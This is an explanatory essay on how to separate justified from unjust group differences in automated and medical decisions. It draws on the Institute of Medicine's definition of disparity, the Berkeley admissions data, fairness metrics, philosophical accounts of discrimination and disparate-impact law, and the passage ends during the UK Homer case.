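# Justified and Unjustified Group Differences in Automated Decisions, and the Role of Domain Knowledge such as Medical Guidelines

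## What separates a group difference from an unjust disparity?

A group difference is any gap between groups in the decisions they receive, the scores a system assigns them or their later outcomes. Hospitals, lenders, employers and courts now use automated systems to rank people or recommend decisions about them, and these systems often treat groups differently on average. For example, a hospital's software may select more women than men for a follow-up scan, and a lender's may approve a smaller share of Black applicants than of white applicants. Some gaps have good reasons, such as medical need, and others reflect discrimination, but the rates alone seldom show which. Philosophers, courts, statisticians and doctors have each tried to distinguish the two, and most of their methods involve identifying the reasons that can justify a gap and then determining how much of the gap those reasons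 leave unexplained.

Medicine has clear cases of both justified and unjust group differences. Cervical cancer screening is a justified one. Clinics invite women and generally do not invite men, and this large difference is uncontroversial because the test is for people who have a cervix. Even here, sex is only a proxy for having a cervix. A woman who has had a hysterectomy may not need the test, and a transgender man may well need it.

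In a clear case of an unjust disparity, two patients reach an emergency department with the same fracture and the same pain, and a doctor gives the Black patient less pain relief than the white one. Nothing about the injury explains the difference. Research on cancer care suggests similar disparities in practice. *Unequal Treatment*, a 2003 National Academies report that the Institute of Medicine prepared for the US Congress, cites work that found racial differences in who received painkillers even after researchers controlled for the stage of the cancer and other clinical factors.

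A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race or sex, on which people presume unequal treatment to be wrong. An allowable factor, such as having a cervix or the severity of a fracture, is one whose influence on a decision people accept as legitimate even if it differs between groups. Dictionaries define "disparity" simply as a difference, as Braveman (2014) points out in *What Are Health Disparities and Health Equity?*, but the people who coined "health disparity" in the United States around 1990 used the word more narrowly. In the narrower sense, a disparity is the part of a group difference that no accepted reason justifies.

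That still leaves open which reasons to accept. In *When does a difference become a disparity?*, Hebert, Sisk and Howell place the competing definitions along a continuum, from differences that suggest little injustice to those that result from overt discrimination. They consider the choice of cut-off subjective, and argue that the perceived size of the injustice depends on how much control a person seems to have over the cause of the difference.

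### The Institute of Medicine's definition

The 2003 committee defined a healthcare disparity as a racial or ethnic difference in the quality of care that does not come from access-related factors, clinical needs, patients' preferences or the appropriateness of the treatment. Researchers still use this definition as a reference point. An accompanying figure, adapted from work by Gomes and McGuire, divides the gap in quality of care between minority and non-minority patients who have equal access. The parts due to clinical need and appropriateness and to patient preferences do not count as disparity. The rest does, and it comes from the way health systems and their legal and regulatory surroundings operate, and from discrimination in the encounter between doctor and patient.

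Need is the easiest part to accept, since sicker patients should get more care. Appropriateness is included because overtreatment can also cause a gap. If white patients undergo heart procedures they do not need, their rate will exceed that of Black patients who are getting the right amount. Researchers tested this explanation for cardiovascular care, and the National Academies committee concluded that overuse among white patients did not account for the gap. A higher rate also does not always mean better care. Black Medicare patients underwent amputations at 3.6 times the rate of white patients, and amputations often happen because earlier care has failed.

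In a footnote, the committee limited "preferences" to choices that patients make with a full and accurate understanding of their options. Turning down surgery after a clear explanation counts as a preference. If a patient refuses because the doctor explained the surgery badly, or because nobody in the clinic spoke the patient's language, the refusal may count as part of the disparity. The committee found that minority patients refused recommended treatment somewhat more often, but that the differences were small and could not fully explain the gaps in care. The definition still matters, because it means that an analyst cannot infer preferences from records of refusals alone.

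The health-system part of a disparity can arise without any individual being prejudiced. The committee cites a study which found that only 25 percent of pharmacies in mainly non-white neighbourhoods had adequate supplies of opioid painkillers, compared with 72 percent in mainly white ones. Patients with identical prescriptions could therefore get unequal pain relief.

The committee also uses "discrimination" to mean more than ill will. The term covers bias, stereotyping and clinical uncertainty. A doctor combines what the patient reports with prior expectations about patients of that age, sex, class or race. When the report is hard to interpret, perhaps because the two communicate poorly, even a well-meaning doctor can rely more on those expectations and give treatment that fits the individual less closely. The committee added that its definitions were not legal ones, since some laws define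 discrimination by intent and others by effects.

The most disputed feature of the definition is that it excludes access-related factors, chiefly insurance and the ability to pay, before dividing up the difference. Congress had asked for an assessment of racial differences that known factors such as insurance could not explain. The exclusion makes the remaining finding hard to dismiss, because a gap between equally insured patients cannot be explained by insurance. But it also leaves out much of what people find unjust. The committee reported that racial gaps shrink considerably, and in a few cases vanish, once researchers control for socioeconomic factors. Insurance coverage also remains uneven. In 2022, 20.9 percent of Hispanic people under 65 had no health insurance, compared with 10.4 percent of Black people and 6.4 percent of white people, according to *Ending Unequal Treatment* (2024),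 the National Academies' successor to the 2003 report. The line between access problems and failures of the health system is also blurry, since a badly stocked local pharmacy could be described as either.

Some researchers who set out to apply the definition have read it broadly. McGuire, Alegria and Cook (2006) restated it as a difference in treatment or access that differences in health status or preferences do not justify, so differences caused by income count as part of the disparity. Using a survey of 9,585 people, they compared outpatient mental health care for white, Black and Latino respondents. They adjusted the minority groups' health status to resemble that of the white group but left the effects of income in the gap, and therefore found larger disparities than rival methods did. The same definition can thus yield two sizes of disparity from the same data, depending on how it is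 read. The narrow reading suits questions about how clinicians treat their patients, and the broad reading suits questions about how well a country's healthcare serves each group.

The 2024 committee took an even broader view. It mostly replaced "disparities" with "inequities" to stress that the differences are avoidable and that social and economic conditions help produce them. It also stopped calling the problem "unequal treatment". Patients with the same diagnosis, such as diabetes or hypertension, often differ in their prognosis and in how they respond to a drug, so identical treatment can fail some of them. Treating groups identically therefore needs justification too.

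### Berkeley, 1973

The best-known example of how much a single factor can matter comes from university admissions. In autumn 1973, the graduate school of the University of California, Berkeley admitted about 44 percent of its 8,442 male applicants and about 35 percent of its 4,321 female applicants, a gap too large to be plausibly explained by chance. Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell examined the records department by department in a 1975 article in *Science*, and the apparent bias against women largely disappeared.

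*Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* (Freedman, Pisani and Purves, 1998) gives the figures for the six largest departments, which received over a third of all applications.

| Department | Share of men admitted | Share of women admitted | Male applicants | Female applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 82% | 825 | 108 |
| B | 63% | 68% | 560 | 25 |
| C | 37% | 34% | 325 | 593 |
| D | 33% | 35% | 417 | 375 |
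| E | 28% | 24% | 191 | 393 |
| F | 6% | 7% | 373 | 341 |
| All six | 45% | 30% | 2,691 | 1,835 |

Women were admitted at higher rates than men in four of the six departments and at slightly lower rates in the other two, yet their overall rate was 15 points lower because they tended to apply to more selective departments. Just over half of the men, but only about 7 percent of the women, applied to departments A or B, which admitted most of their applicants. Most women applied to departments that rejected most applicants. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. Freedman and colleagues removed the effect of department choice by weighting each department's admission rate by its total number of applicants, using the same weights for both sexes. The resulting rates were 39 percent for men and 43 percent for women.

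Whether the university treated women fairly therefore depends on whether department choice is an allowable factor. Bickel and his colleagues thought that the admissions committees had on the whole behaved fairly, and traced the gap to earlier stages of education, where women were "shunted by their socialization" towards crowded and poorly funded fields. If they were right, the committees were not at fault, but that does not show that women chose their departments freely. Some departments may have been known to treat women badly, or may have advertised in ways that put them off. In either case, the university would have helped cause the pattern that seems to excuse it. Under the test that Hebert and colleagues describe, the answer would depend largely on how much control one thinks a woman in 1973 had over her choice of field.

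The adjusted figures also don't account for the applicants' qualifications, so the table is compatible with either fair or biased committees. If the few women who applied to department A were much stronger candidates than the men, their admission rate of 82 percent could still be too low, even though the men's was 62 percent.

Medical researchers face the same decision whenever they adjust a comparison. *Variation in Opioid Agonist Dosing in Clinical Trials by Race and Ethnicity* analyzes the doses of methadone and buprenorphine that patients received for opioid addiction. It is unusually explicit that the choice of what to adjust for "reflects a value judgment" about which sources of difference are allowable, so it runs the analysis with two different sets of factors.

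### Three measures of fairness, and what they leave out

People who build and audit automated systems usually begin with simpler measures. *What is Fair?* (Gao, Chou et al., 2024) reviews more than a dozen that researchers have applied to health, most of which are based on three ideas.

Demographic parity requires the decision at issue, favourable or not, to be made at the same rate in each group. Error-rate parity requires equal rates of mistakes, measured against a reference answer such as a later diagnosis. For example, the system should miss the same share of ill patients in each group and wrongly flag the same share of healthy ones. Calibration requires risk scores to match actual outcomes within each group. Of the people in a group who are given a 60 percent risk of illness, 60 percent should turn out to be ill.

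An invented example shows how the three can differ. Groups A and B each have 1,000 patients, and 300 patients in group A and 200 in group B have a certain disease. A clinic can choose between three versions of the software it uses to flag patients for further tests.

| Version | Group | Flagged | Ill patients missed | Healthy patients flagged | Ill among the flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | A | 300 (30%) | 90 of 300 (30%) | 90 of 700 (13%) | 210 of 300 (70%) |
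| | B | 300 (30%) | 20 of 200 (10%) | 120 of 800 (15%) | 180 of 300 (60%) |
| Error-rate parity | A | 310 (31%) | 60 of 300 (20%) | 70 of 700 (10%) | 240 of 310 (77%) |
| | B | 240 (24%) | 40 of 200 (20%) | 80 of 800 (10%) | 160 of 240 (67%) |
| Calibration | A | 400 (40%) | 60 of 300 (20%) | 160 of 700 (23%) | 240 of 400 (60%) |
| | B | 200 (20%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 80 of 800 (10%) | 120 of 200 (60%) |

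The calibrated version gives every patient a risk of either 60 or 10 percent, and the clinic flags everyone at 60. The scores are accurate in both groups. Among patients with the low score, 60 of 600 are ill in group A and 80 of 800 in group B, or 10 percent in each. Yet the software misses 40 percent of the ill patients in group B and only 20 percent of those in group A.

Better software would not remove the conflict unless it were perfect, because the conflict comes from arithmetic. Among flagged patients,

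odds of being ill = (odds of being ill in the group) × (share of ill patients flagged ÷ share of healthy patients flagged).

With equal error rates, the last ratio is the same for both groups, here 0.8 ÷ 0.1 = 8. But the starting odds are 300 to 700 in group A and 200 to 800 in group B, so the odds after a flag also differ, and a flagged person in group A is more likely to have the condition than one in group B. Demographic parity is even less suitable, because a perfect test would violate it by flagging 300 people in one group and 200 in the other. Gao and colleagues note that this is why health researchers seldom use it. Many illnesses are more common in one group than another. Multiple sclerosis, for example, affects more women than men.

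Even if the clinic settles on one of the versions, it will not know whether the difference it has accepted is just. Group A might have more of the disease because of inherited biology or because a city put a lead smelter in its neighbourhood, and every number in the table would be the same either way. If the smelter is the cause, the clinic is surely right to test group A more often, even though an injustice caused the extra illness. None of the three measures can distinguish these cases, because each is calculated only from the system's output, the recorded outcome and the group label.

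The recorded outcome can also be flawed. Gao and colleagues describe a commercial tool that chose patients for extra care by using predicted healthcare costs as a proxy for need. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. An audit that checked the tool's predictions only against recorded costs could have missed this.

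One further measure, conditional parity, takes account of the reasons for a group difference. It requires equal rates of favourable decisions among people who are alike on a chosen set of allowable factors. In symbols, with D for the decision, A for the group and Z for the factors, P(D = 1 | Z, A = a) should be the same for every group a. The Berkeley comparison by department is conditional parity with department as Z, and a hospital might use age and existing illnesses. The result depends on which factors are included in Z, and somebody has to choose them because the formula does not specify them.

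### Clinical guidelines as a candidate list

Medicine seems to have such lists already. A clinical guideline is a set of care recommendations that a medical body issues after reviewing the evidence. It typically sets out which patients should have a test or treatment and which characteristics should change the decision, such as age, symptoms, test results and earlier illness. That is close to what conditional parity needs. An auditor could take the characteristics in the guideline as Z, compare patients who are alike on them, and treat any remaining gap between groups as suspect. The list would be public, and experts would have written it before any dispute about a particular system arose, without the developer's involvement. In most cases it would also leave out income and insurance, so gaps due to money would stay visible, as they do in the method of McGuire and colleagues. The 2003 committee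 saw guidelines as a remedy for unequal care and recommended that health systems base resource allocation on them.

The reliability of the lists depends partly on how expert panels write these documents, and the 2024 National Academies committee noted that the panels often include few members of minority groups. A more awkward problem is that some guidelines and diagnostic algorithms adjust for race or ethnicity directly. *Eliminating health care inequities through strengthening access to care* describes an algorithm that uses race or ethnicity to estimate a woman's chance of a successful vaginal birth after a caesarean, and therefore predicts lower success for some groups. An auditor who copied the algorithm's inputs into the list of allowable factors would have approved the influence of race before the audit began.

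## Does the purpose of a practice settle which reasons count?

Conditional parity is a mathematical form of the old rule to treat like cases alike. Neither the formula nor the rule specifies which similarities matter. Some philosophers have tried to determine which do by asking what a practice such as medicine is for, and others by asking what makes unequal treatment wrong. A single invented case helps test their answers.

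A public hospital has 120 courses of a drug for a fatal lung disease and 200 patients who need it. All are equally ill, and nobody recovers without the drug. A hundred come from Hillside, where most residents are white, and a hundred from Riverside, where most are Black. The drug cures 75 percent of patients whose lungs are otherwise healthy, but only 25 percent of those with old scarring. Twenty of the Hillside patients and 60 of the Riverside patients have this scarring.

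If the hospital sets out to treat like cases alike, it could count all 200 patients as alike because they have the same disease, and hold a lottery. It could also decide that scarring makes patients unalike and treat the 120 whose lungs are clear, or it could sort patients by district. All three policies are consistent with the rule. Westen (1982), in *The Empty Idea of Equality*, concludes that the principle has no content. He argues that people need some outside value to determine which persons and which treatments are alike before they can apply the principle, and that once they have that value, the principle is superfluous. If the hospital's standard is that everyone with clear lungs gets the drug, adding "and treat equals equally" changes nobody's treatment. Burton, in *Comment On "Empty Ideas"*, quotes the thesis in its stronger form, that statements about equality reduce to simpler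 statements about rights and that expressing rights as equality only causes confusion.

The principle almost certainly needs outside values, but it is less clear that this makes it superfluous, at least when a good is scarce. No patient here has a right to the drug, since there isn't enough of it. Yet a Riverside patient can complain if the hospital turns her away and treats a Hillside patient with an identical scan. Westen could reply that the Riverside patient has a right to be judged by the same criteria, but that right is hard to state without mentioning the other patient.

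The philosopher Bernard Williams had seen the problem two decades earlier, in his 1962 essay "The Idea of Equality" (reprinted in *In the Beginning Was the Deed*, 2005). Williams notes that someone who treats Black people differently just because they are Black has, formally, given a general reason. But he denies that just any consideration can count as a moral reason. He compares treating people worse merely for their colour to the whim of an emperor who executes everybody whose name contains three Rs. He observes that even people who practise such discrimination seldom cite colour alone. They claim that the group is stupid or irresponsible, which, if true, might at least be relevant.

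### What medicine is for

Williams distinguishes goods that answer a need, such as medical care, from goods that reward merit. He writes that "the proper ground of distribution of medical care is ill health", and calls this a necessary truth. Where treatment costs money, wealth becomes a further condition for receiving it, and poor people go without care that rich people with the same illness receive. Williams calls this irrational because the reasons for giving care do not control who gets it.

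Williams anticipates the reply that illness gives a person the right to care, while money is only the means of securing it. One could defend the courts in the same way in a country where everyone had a right to a fair trial but only the rich could get one, and Williams thinks talk of such a right would be hollow. He therefore requires that a reason for unequal treatment be relevant to the good being distributed and that it actually determine how people are treated.

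The hospital would fail this test if it auctioned the drug or sorted patients by race. Beyond that, illness is little help in choosing among the 200 patients, because they are all equally ill. Williams calls a good "fortuitously limited" when more people qualify for it than the supply can serve, but he introduces the term while discussing education and does not offer a rationing rule for medicine. Two doctors could both appeal to the purpose of medicine and still disagree. One who thinks it exists to cure as many people as possible would choose the patients with clear lungs, while one who thinks it exists to answer the need of each sick person might prefer a lottery.

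Williams discusses a similar dispute about merit. A defender of expensive English private schools might deny that intelligence is the ground for admission and claim that the schools exist to maintain a tradition of leadership. Williams argues that the two sides then disagree about what kind of good the school provides as well as who should get it, and that education can sensibly serve only a limited number of purposes. The same seems true of medicine, whose purpose rules out many factors but doesn't rank the ones that remain.

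Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, argues that whether a characteristic justifies unequal treatment in automated scoring depends on the purpose and context of the procedure. Insurers may charge young drivers more, for example, although age is often a protected attribute. A fixed list of forbidden attributes therefore cannot separate fair from unfair treatment.

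### Whose purpose, and who owns the drug?

The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick objects that even a clear purpose may not bind the people who do the work. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he reads Williams as claiming that an activity such as doctoring has an "internal goal", and that need for that goal is the only proper basis for distributing the activity. By the same logic, barbers would have to serve whoever most needed a haircut, and gardeners would have to work on the most neglected lawns. But a barber may have taken up the trade because he likes conversation, or to pay his tuition, and Nozick sees nothing unjust in his choosing talkative customers or good tippers.

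Nozick asks why doctors should be less free than barbers. If the answer depends on the meaning of the word "doctoring", he replies, we can imagine "schmoctoring", which is the same activity except that its goal is to earn money for the practitioner. Williams has given no reason why schmoctors should treat the neediest first. Nozick suspects that Williams's argument depends on another claim, that society should provide for its members' important needs. That claim would also cover food, even though farming has no internal goal that refers to other people. He argues that it also needs its own defence, because the things people need usually belong to someone already, and the owners may decide who gets them and on what grounds.

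This is a good objection to deriving duties from definitions. It has less force against a public hospital, which bought its drug with taxpayers' money, some of it from Riverside, so the staff are handing out something that isn't theirs. Also, if owners may choose on any grounds they like, a doctor in private practice may turn patients away for being Black, and Nozick's argument provides no basis for calling that unjust.

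Michael Walzer, a political theorist, argues that the duty comes from the community. In his book *Spheres of Justice*, he claims that the social meaning of each good determines how people should distribute it. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin summarised the theory in his April 1983 review for The New York Review of Books. On Walzer's reading of American conventions, medicine should be distributed by need, honours by desert, higher education by talent and jobs by the needs of the employer. Success in one sphere must not bring control of another, so the rich may buy yachts but not votes. Walzer can therefore answer Nozick without relying on the definition of doctoring. He argues that so long as a community pays for research, hospitals and doctors' fees, it must make the resulting care equally available to all its citizens.

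Dworkin objected that Americans share no such understanding of medicine. They pay for the care of the old and some of the poor, but the rich can buy much better care for themselves. He asked whether the social meaning of medicine includes free elective surgery, or a heart transplant for everyone who needs one. In an exchange printed in The New York Review of Books that July, Walzer replied that people who disagree within a tradition are interpreting principles they share, much as judges do in hard cases, and that some interpretations are better than others. Dworkin answered that one could read the American record as a market system with some lapses, as a need-based system with some lapses, or as a deliberate compromise. He argued that choosing between these readings requires asking which is the most just, and that the tradition alone cannot settle that question.

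Shared meanings can also be unjust. Dworkin pointed out that, on Walzer's account, a caste system is just in a society whose traditions accept it. Suppose the city has always served Hillside first, and even people in Riverside have come to think this natural. The hospital would then respect the local meaning of medicine by sending Riverside patients to the back of the queue. Walzer allows for social critics, who can show that powerful people have distorted the way a community distributes its goods. But these critics need a local principle to appeal to, and there may not be one. Williams had noted that people who suffer extreme degradation may come to see themselves as their exploiters do, which makes their agreement poor evidence of justice.

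Dworkin argued that justice is "our critic not our mirror", meaning that a society's accepted practices can themselves be unjust. The same caution applies to a clinical guideline, which records what a profession currently accepts as a reason for treatment.

### What makes unequal treatment wrong

Another way to find the legitimate reasons is to start with what makes discrimination wrong and ask which reasons that excludes. The word "discrimination" doesn't have to imply a wrong. *Grounding Unlawful Discrimination* (Foran, 2022) quotes a neutral definition by the legal scholar Benjamin Eidelson, in which discriminating means treating one person less favourably than another on the basis of some property. In this sense, the hospital discriminates whenever it chooses by any method other than a lottery. Foran mentions several things that can make such treatment impermissible, including disrespect,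 subordination and harm.

If the staff put Riverside patients last because they value those lives less, their disrespect is wrong in itself, and would be even if a late delivery of the drug meant that everyone got a course in time. The account is harder to apply to people who have no such attitude. Foran describes an example from the legal philosopher Deborah Hellman, in which an employer refuses to hire women aged 20 to 40 because of what their pregnancies would cost the business. The employer may feel no hostility towards women, but Hellman thinks the policy is still open to moral criticism.

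One can deal with such cases by asking what an act expresses instead of what the person felt. Moreau (2020), in *Faces of Inequality*, describes Hellman's theory this way, as the view that discrimination subordinates people by demeaning them. A sign at the hospital reading "Hillside patients first" would demean people from Riverside whatever the management meant by it. Giving every patient a lung scan probably would not demean them, even though twice as many Hillside patients would qualify for the drug.

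An account based on harm considers only what happens to people, not attitudes or meanings. But discrimination can reduce total harm. If the hospital has no scanner, it will cure more people by serving Hillside first than by holding a lottery. To condemn that policy, a defender of the harm account must give extra weight to people who are already badly off, or consider more than this one decision. Lippert-Rasmussen takes the wider view in *Indirect Discrimination Is Not Necessarily Unjust*. He argues that a rule that puts a group at a disadvantage for one benefit is not unjust if the overall distribution of benefits and burdens is just. He also holds that justice concerns individuals, and that group averages don't show how harms and benefits are distributed within each group.

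Grote and Keeling, in *On Algorithmic Fairness in Medical Practice*, imagine skin-cancer software that is 20 percent less accurate for Black patients than for white ones. They suggest that lower accuracy for golfers might be a flaw in the model without being a moral wrong, because playing golf is not morally relevant in the way that race is. But a missed tumour harms a golfer just as much, so whatever makes the racial gap morally worse must lie outside the single diagnosis, perhaps in the other disadvantages that Black patients already face.

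Hinsch makes a similar point about hiring. A single biased employer treats women unfairly, but they can find work elsewhere, and he does not think this amounts to the specific wrong of discrimination. That wrong arises when many such practices add up.

### When group membership predicts something relevant

Statistical discrimination means judging individuals by the record of a group they belong to. It need not involve prejudice or false beliefs. Suppose the hospital has no scanner but knows that the drug cures 65 percent of Hillside patients and 45 percent of Riverside patients. It could use a patient's district as a proxy for the state of their lungs. The table compares this policy with three others.

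| Policy | Hillside patients treated | Riverside patients treated | Expected recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery among all 200 | 60 | 60 | 66 |
| Hillside first, then a lottery in Riverside | 100 | 20 | 74 |
| Scan everyone and treat clear lungs | 80 | 40 | 90 |
| Equal numbers from each district, clear lungs first | 60 | 60 | 80 |

Serving Hillside first would save about eight more people than a lottery. But about 32 of the 40 Riverside patients with clear lungs would go without the drug, while all 20 Hillside patients with scarred lungs would get it. Hinsch describes a well-qualified woman in a similar position. Employers hesitate to promote her because women leave promising careers more often than men do, although she has never considered leaving. She asks them not to judge her by her group. Hinsch thinks the problem is less that employers use probabilities than that they base them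 on too little information, since she also belongs to groups defined by her education, age and professional record.

With a scanner, the hospital would save 90 people instead of 74 and would not need to consider where anyone lives. Accuracy can therefore justify using a group label only while nobody can measure the relevant trait directly at a reasonable cost.

Sometimes the label still improves a prediction after the analyst has included everything else. Hinsch calls a factor substantively relevant if it helps to bring about the outcome, as scarring does by making the drug less effective, and predictively relevant if it merely correlates with the outcome, as living in Riverside does. Hinsch thinks predictive relevance can justify worse treatment, at least in automated scoring, although many people think only substantive relevance can. Hinsch would therefore allow gender to count for or against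 a job candidate if it really predicts performance. The same argument from accuracy arises when a medical formula includes race.

However, he requires predictions to be equally reliable in every group. Computer-based assessments of cognitive ability, for instance, often predict job performance less well for women than for men, so women are more likely to be misjudged. The lung scan meets this condition because, in both districts, 75 percent of the patients it selects will recover, and 25 percent of those it rejects would have recovered with the drug.

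Yet the policy misses many more of the patients whom the drug could have saved in Riverside than in Hillside. The drug would have cured 45 of the 100 patients in Riverside, and the hospital fails to treat 15 of them. In Hillside it would have cured 65, and the hospital fails to treat five of them. This is again the conflict between calibration and error-rate parity. Hinsch argues that equal predictive values are the only formal test of a fair procedure. He treats the unequal misses as a matter of distributive justice, which concerns whether the burden on each person is proportionate and whether the overall distribution is just. The distinction is useful, but it also shows how little accuracy can justify, since a hospital can prove that its procedure is sound and still have to defend the result.

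### When injustice caused the illness

Suppose that for decades the city enforced its housing code in Hillside but not in Riverside, and many Riverside tenants developed lung scars after years of breathing mould. The scan is accurate, and scarring does make the drug less effective. It is less clear that the hospital can treat scarring as an innocent reason.

Hellman (2020), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, distinguishes injustice that makes data inaccurate from injustice that accurate data reflect. Biased managers who underrate women produce false data, and better records would remove the error. But injustice can also leave people with fewer skills, less wealth or poorer health, and data that show these effects are correct. Better measurement does not help in such cases, so she expects them to make up a growing share of the problem as data collection improves.

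Williams had imagined a similar case, in which a society has always recruited its warriors from rich families. Reformers open the posts to everyone through a test of strength, but the rich still win nearly all of them because the poor are underfed. The rich reply that they exclude people for being weak, and that the poor are merely unfortunate to be weak. Williams finds this answer feeble, even cynical, because everyone knows that poverty causes the weakness and that something could be done about it. He argues that if reform could cure a disadvantage, we should regard it as part of how people are treated, not part of who they are. The hospital could offer the same excuse by saying that it turns patients away only because their lungs are scarred, even if living in Riverside is what scarred them.

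Still, the natural remedy in Williams's story is to feed the poor, and in the hospital's city it is to repair the flats. Neither remedy helps a doctor decide what to do this week about scars that have already formed. Hellman's principle applies to that decision. She argues that an actor compounds an injustice by taking the injustice or its immediate effects as a reason for action and thereby making the harm worse or more lasting.

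Hellman's clearest example is a life insurer that charges Amy, a victim of domestic abuse, a higher premium because abused women are more likely to die in the coming year. The premium accurately reflects her risk, but it adds a financial harm to the physical one. In another example, an employer rejects Aliyah because she lacks skills that her unjustly underfunded school failed to teach her. The employer may know nothing about the school. Hellman thinks the employer still bears some responsibility, though less than the state, because it chose the hiring criteria.

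Hellman developed the idea of a duty to avoid compounding injustice in part from a 1969 American case, which she discusses in *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice* (2017). The court barred a seniority system that effectively kept Black workers out of a company's better-paid jobs. For statistical discrimination, the principle also raises the question of why a proxy predicts the trait of interest. In *Sex, Causation, and Algorithms*, Hellman argues that courts should ask this when sex is the proxy, and should presume its use unlawful if earlier injustice is the likely reason.

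By this standard, the hospital compounds an injustice when it refuses the drug to a Riverside tenant because of her scars, since the mould has already damaged her health. Her poor health remains a relevant reason, but the hospital now has a moral reason not to act on it. Hellman allows other reasons to outweigh that one. If the hospital gave each district an equal number of courses of the drug, about ten fewer people would recover than under the scan alone, and it might reasonably decide that this loss is too great.

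Where poor health entitles people to more care, as Williams assumed, acting on it can offset some of the earlier injustice. If the hospital sent specialist nurses to everyone with scarred lungs, Riverside would benefit most. But when poor health counts against patients, as a sign that treatment will do them less good, acting on it compounds the injustice. The Institute of Medicine's definition of a disparity allows both kinds of reason, under clinical need and appropriateness. An auditor who simply lists "health status" as an allowable factor will not distinguish the two.

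Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, agrees with Hellman that accurate predictions can be objectionable, but he thinks the problem is their future effects. He argues that inequality does special damage when it follows a visible trait such as race. Employers start to use race as a proxy for skill, people who expect rejection invest less in their skills, and the stereotype becomes self-fulfilling. Segregated neighbourhoods and social networks concentrate the losses, and stigma reduces other people's sympathy. Accurate selection reproduces these patterns, so Eidelson's objection would apply even to an all-knowing employer who always picked the best candidates, if those candidates were disproportionately white and male.

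The two views can reach different conclusions when the history changes. If Riverside's scars came from natural dust that nobody could have prevented, sending most of the drug to Hillside would compound no earlier wrong, but it would still deepen a racial inequality, so Eidelson's objection would still apply. If an employer had illegally exposed a single Hillside patient to fumes, refusing him the drug would compound an injustice in Hellman's sense without adding to any racial pattern.

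Eidelson's approach is easier to apply, because the hospital doesn't have to find out whether each patient's scars came from mould, smoking or an old infection. But many people would think that a tenant whom the city left in a mouldy flat has a stronger claim than a neighbour with identical scars from another cause. Hellman's account explains why she might, while Eidelson's cannot.

Both objections must be weighed against the good the drug can do. Equal shares would move 20 courses from Hillside patients with a 75 percent chance of recovery to Riverside patients with a 25 percent chance, so about 10 fewer patients would recover. That is a serious loss, and it may be better to use the scan and make the city repair the housing and compensate the tenants. If the drug cured 70 percent of patients with scarred lungs instead of 25 percent, equal shares would mean only about one fewer recovery,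 and the case for them would be much stronger.

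## What does the law accept as a justification?

A court hearing a complaint from the Riverside patients would apply rules about what each side has to prove, and could do so without deciding whether discrimination is wrong because it demeans people, harms them or compounds an earlier injustice. The rules depend on how race entered the decision. If the hospital sorted patients by race, American lawyers would call that disparate treatment, and European and British lawyers would call it direct discrimination. If the hospital applied one rule to everybody and the rule left Black patients worse off, the terms are disparate impact and indirect discrimination. "Disparate" describes any unequal effect, whether or not it is justified, so a practice with a disparate impact may be lawful.

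### Griggs and the three-step test

The American law on neutral rules with unequal effects goes back to Griggs v. Duke Power, which the Supreme Court decided in 1971. Until 1965 the company's plant in Draper, North Carolina, employed Black workers only in the labour department, where the highest-paid jobs paid less than the lowest-paid jobs in any other department. Since 1955 the company had required a high school diploma for most jobs in the other departments. On 2 July 1965, the day Title VII of the Civil Rights Act began to prohibit racial discrimination in employment, it added two general aptitude tests.

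The diploma and test requirements applied to everyone, and the lower courts found no racial purpose behind them. The company also paid two-thirds of the tuition for employees who wanted to finish high school. But in the 1960 census, only 12 percent of Black men in North Carolina had a diploma, compared with 34 percent of white men, and the Court linked such unequal results to segregated schooling. White employees without diplomas who had joined before the rule were doing their jobs well and winning promotions. The company had assumed that the requirements would improve its workforce but had never studied whether diplomas or test scores predicted job performance.

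The Court ruled unanimously for the workers. It held that an employer may not use a requirement that shuts out Black workers, even with good intentions, unless it can show that the requirement relates to the job. The Court called this standard "business necessity". Its reasoning is close to Williams's, because it accepted that a diploma may reveal something about a person in general but wanted evidence of fitness for the particular job.

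In 1975 the Court added a question about alternatives. It lightened the employer's burden in 1989, and Congress reversed that change in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which wrote the test into Title VII:

1. The worker identifies a particular practice and shows that it has a disparate impact.
2. The employer must then prove that the practice is job-related for the position and consistent with business necessity.
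3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that a less discriminatory practice would serve the employer's needs and that the employer refuses to adopt it.

Workers may challenge a whole decision process as one practice if they show that its elements cannot be separated for analysis. That could matter for software that combines hundreds of inputs into a single score.

Under Title VI of the same Act, agencies and courts adapted the test to programmes that receive federal money, including hospitals. Suppose the invented hospital had faced such a claim before the changes of 2025 and 2026. Its policy of serving Hillside first treats all 100 Hillside patients and only 20 from Riverside, so the Riverside patients could easily meet the first step. The hospital could answer that its policy saves 74 people, while a lottery saves 66. But it would lose at the third step if it could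 obtain a scanner, because scanning everyone saves 90 people and treats 40 from Riverside.

The scanning policy is much harder to challenge. Under it, the hospital still treats twice as many people from Hillside, but equal shares would mean about ten fewer recoveries, so the hospital could argue that equal shares serve its purpose less well. The test has no step for deciding whether equality is worth losing ten recoveries, or who caused the scarring.

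### Legitimate aims and proportionate means

European law developed a similar test in a dispute about pensions. Bilka, a German department store, excluded many part-time workers from its pension scheme, and most of them were women. It wanted to discourage part-time work because part-timers tended to refuse to work late afternoons and Saturdays. In 1986 the European Court of Justice held that the store could keep the rule only if the rule met a real business need and was suitable and necessary for meeting it. The EU's Race Equality Directive of 2000, which covers healthcare as well as employment, uses much the same test. A neutral rule that puts people of one ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it has a legitimate aim and the means of achieving that aim are appropriate and necessary.

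Britain's Equality Act 2010 requires "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim". The UK Supreme Court considered another educational requirement under similar wording in Homer v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire Police (2012). The employer required a law degree for its top pay grade, and Terence Homer, who was in his sixties, would have reached retirement age before he could finish one. The Court accepted that the rule put people of his age at a disadvantage. It sent the question of justification back to the employment tribunal, which had to weigh the importance of the aim against the rule's effect on people like Homer and consider whether existing staff needed the degree as much as new recruits did.

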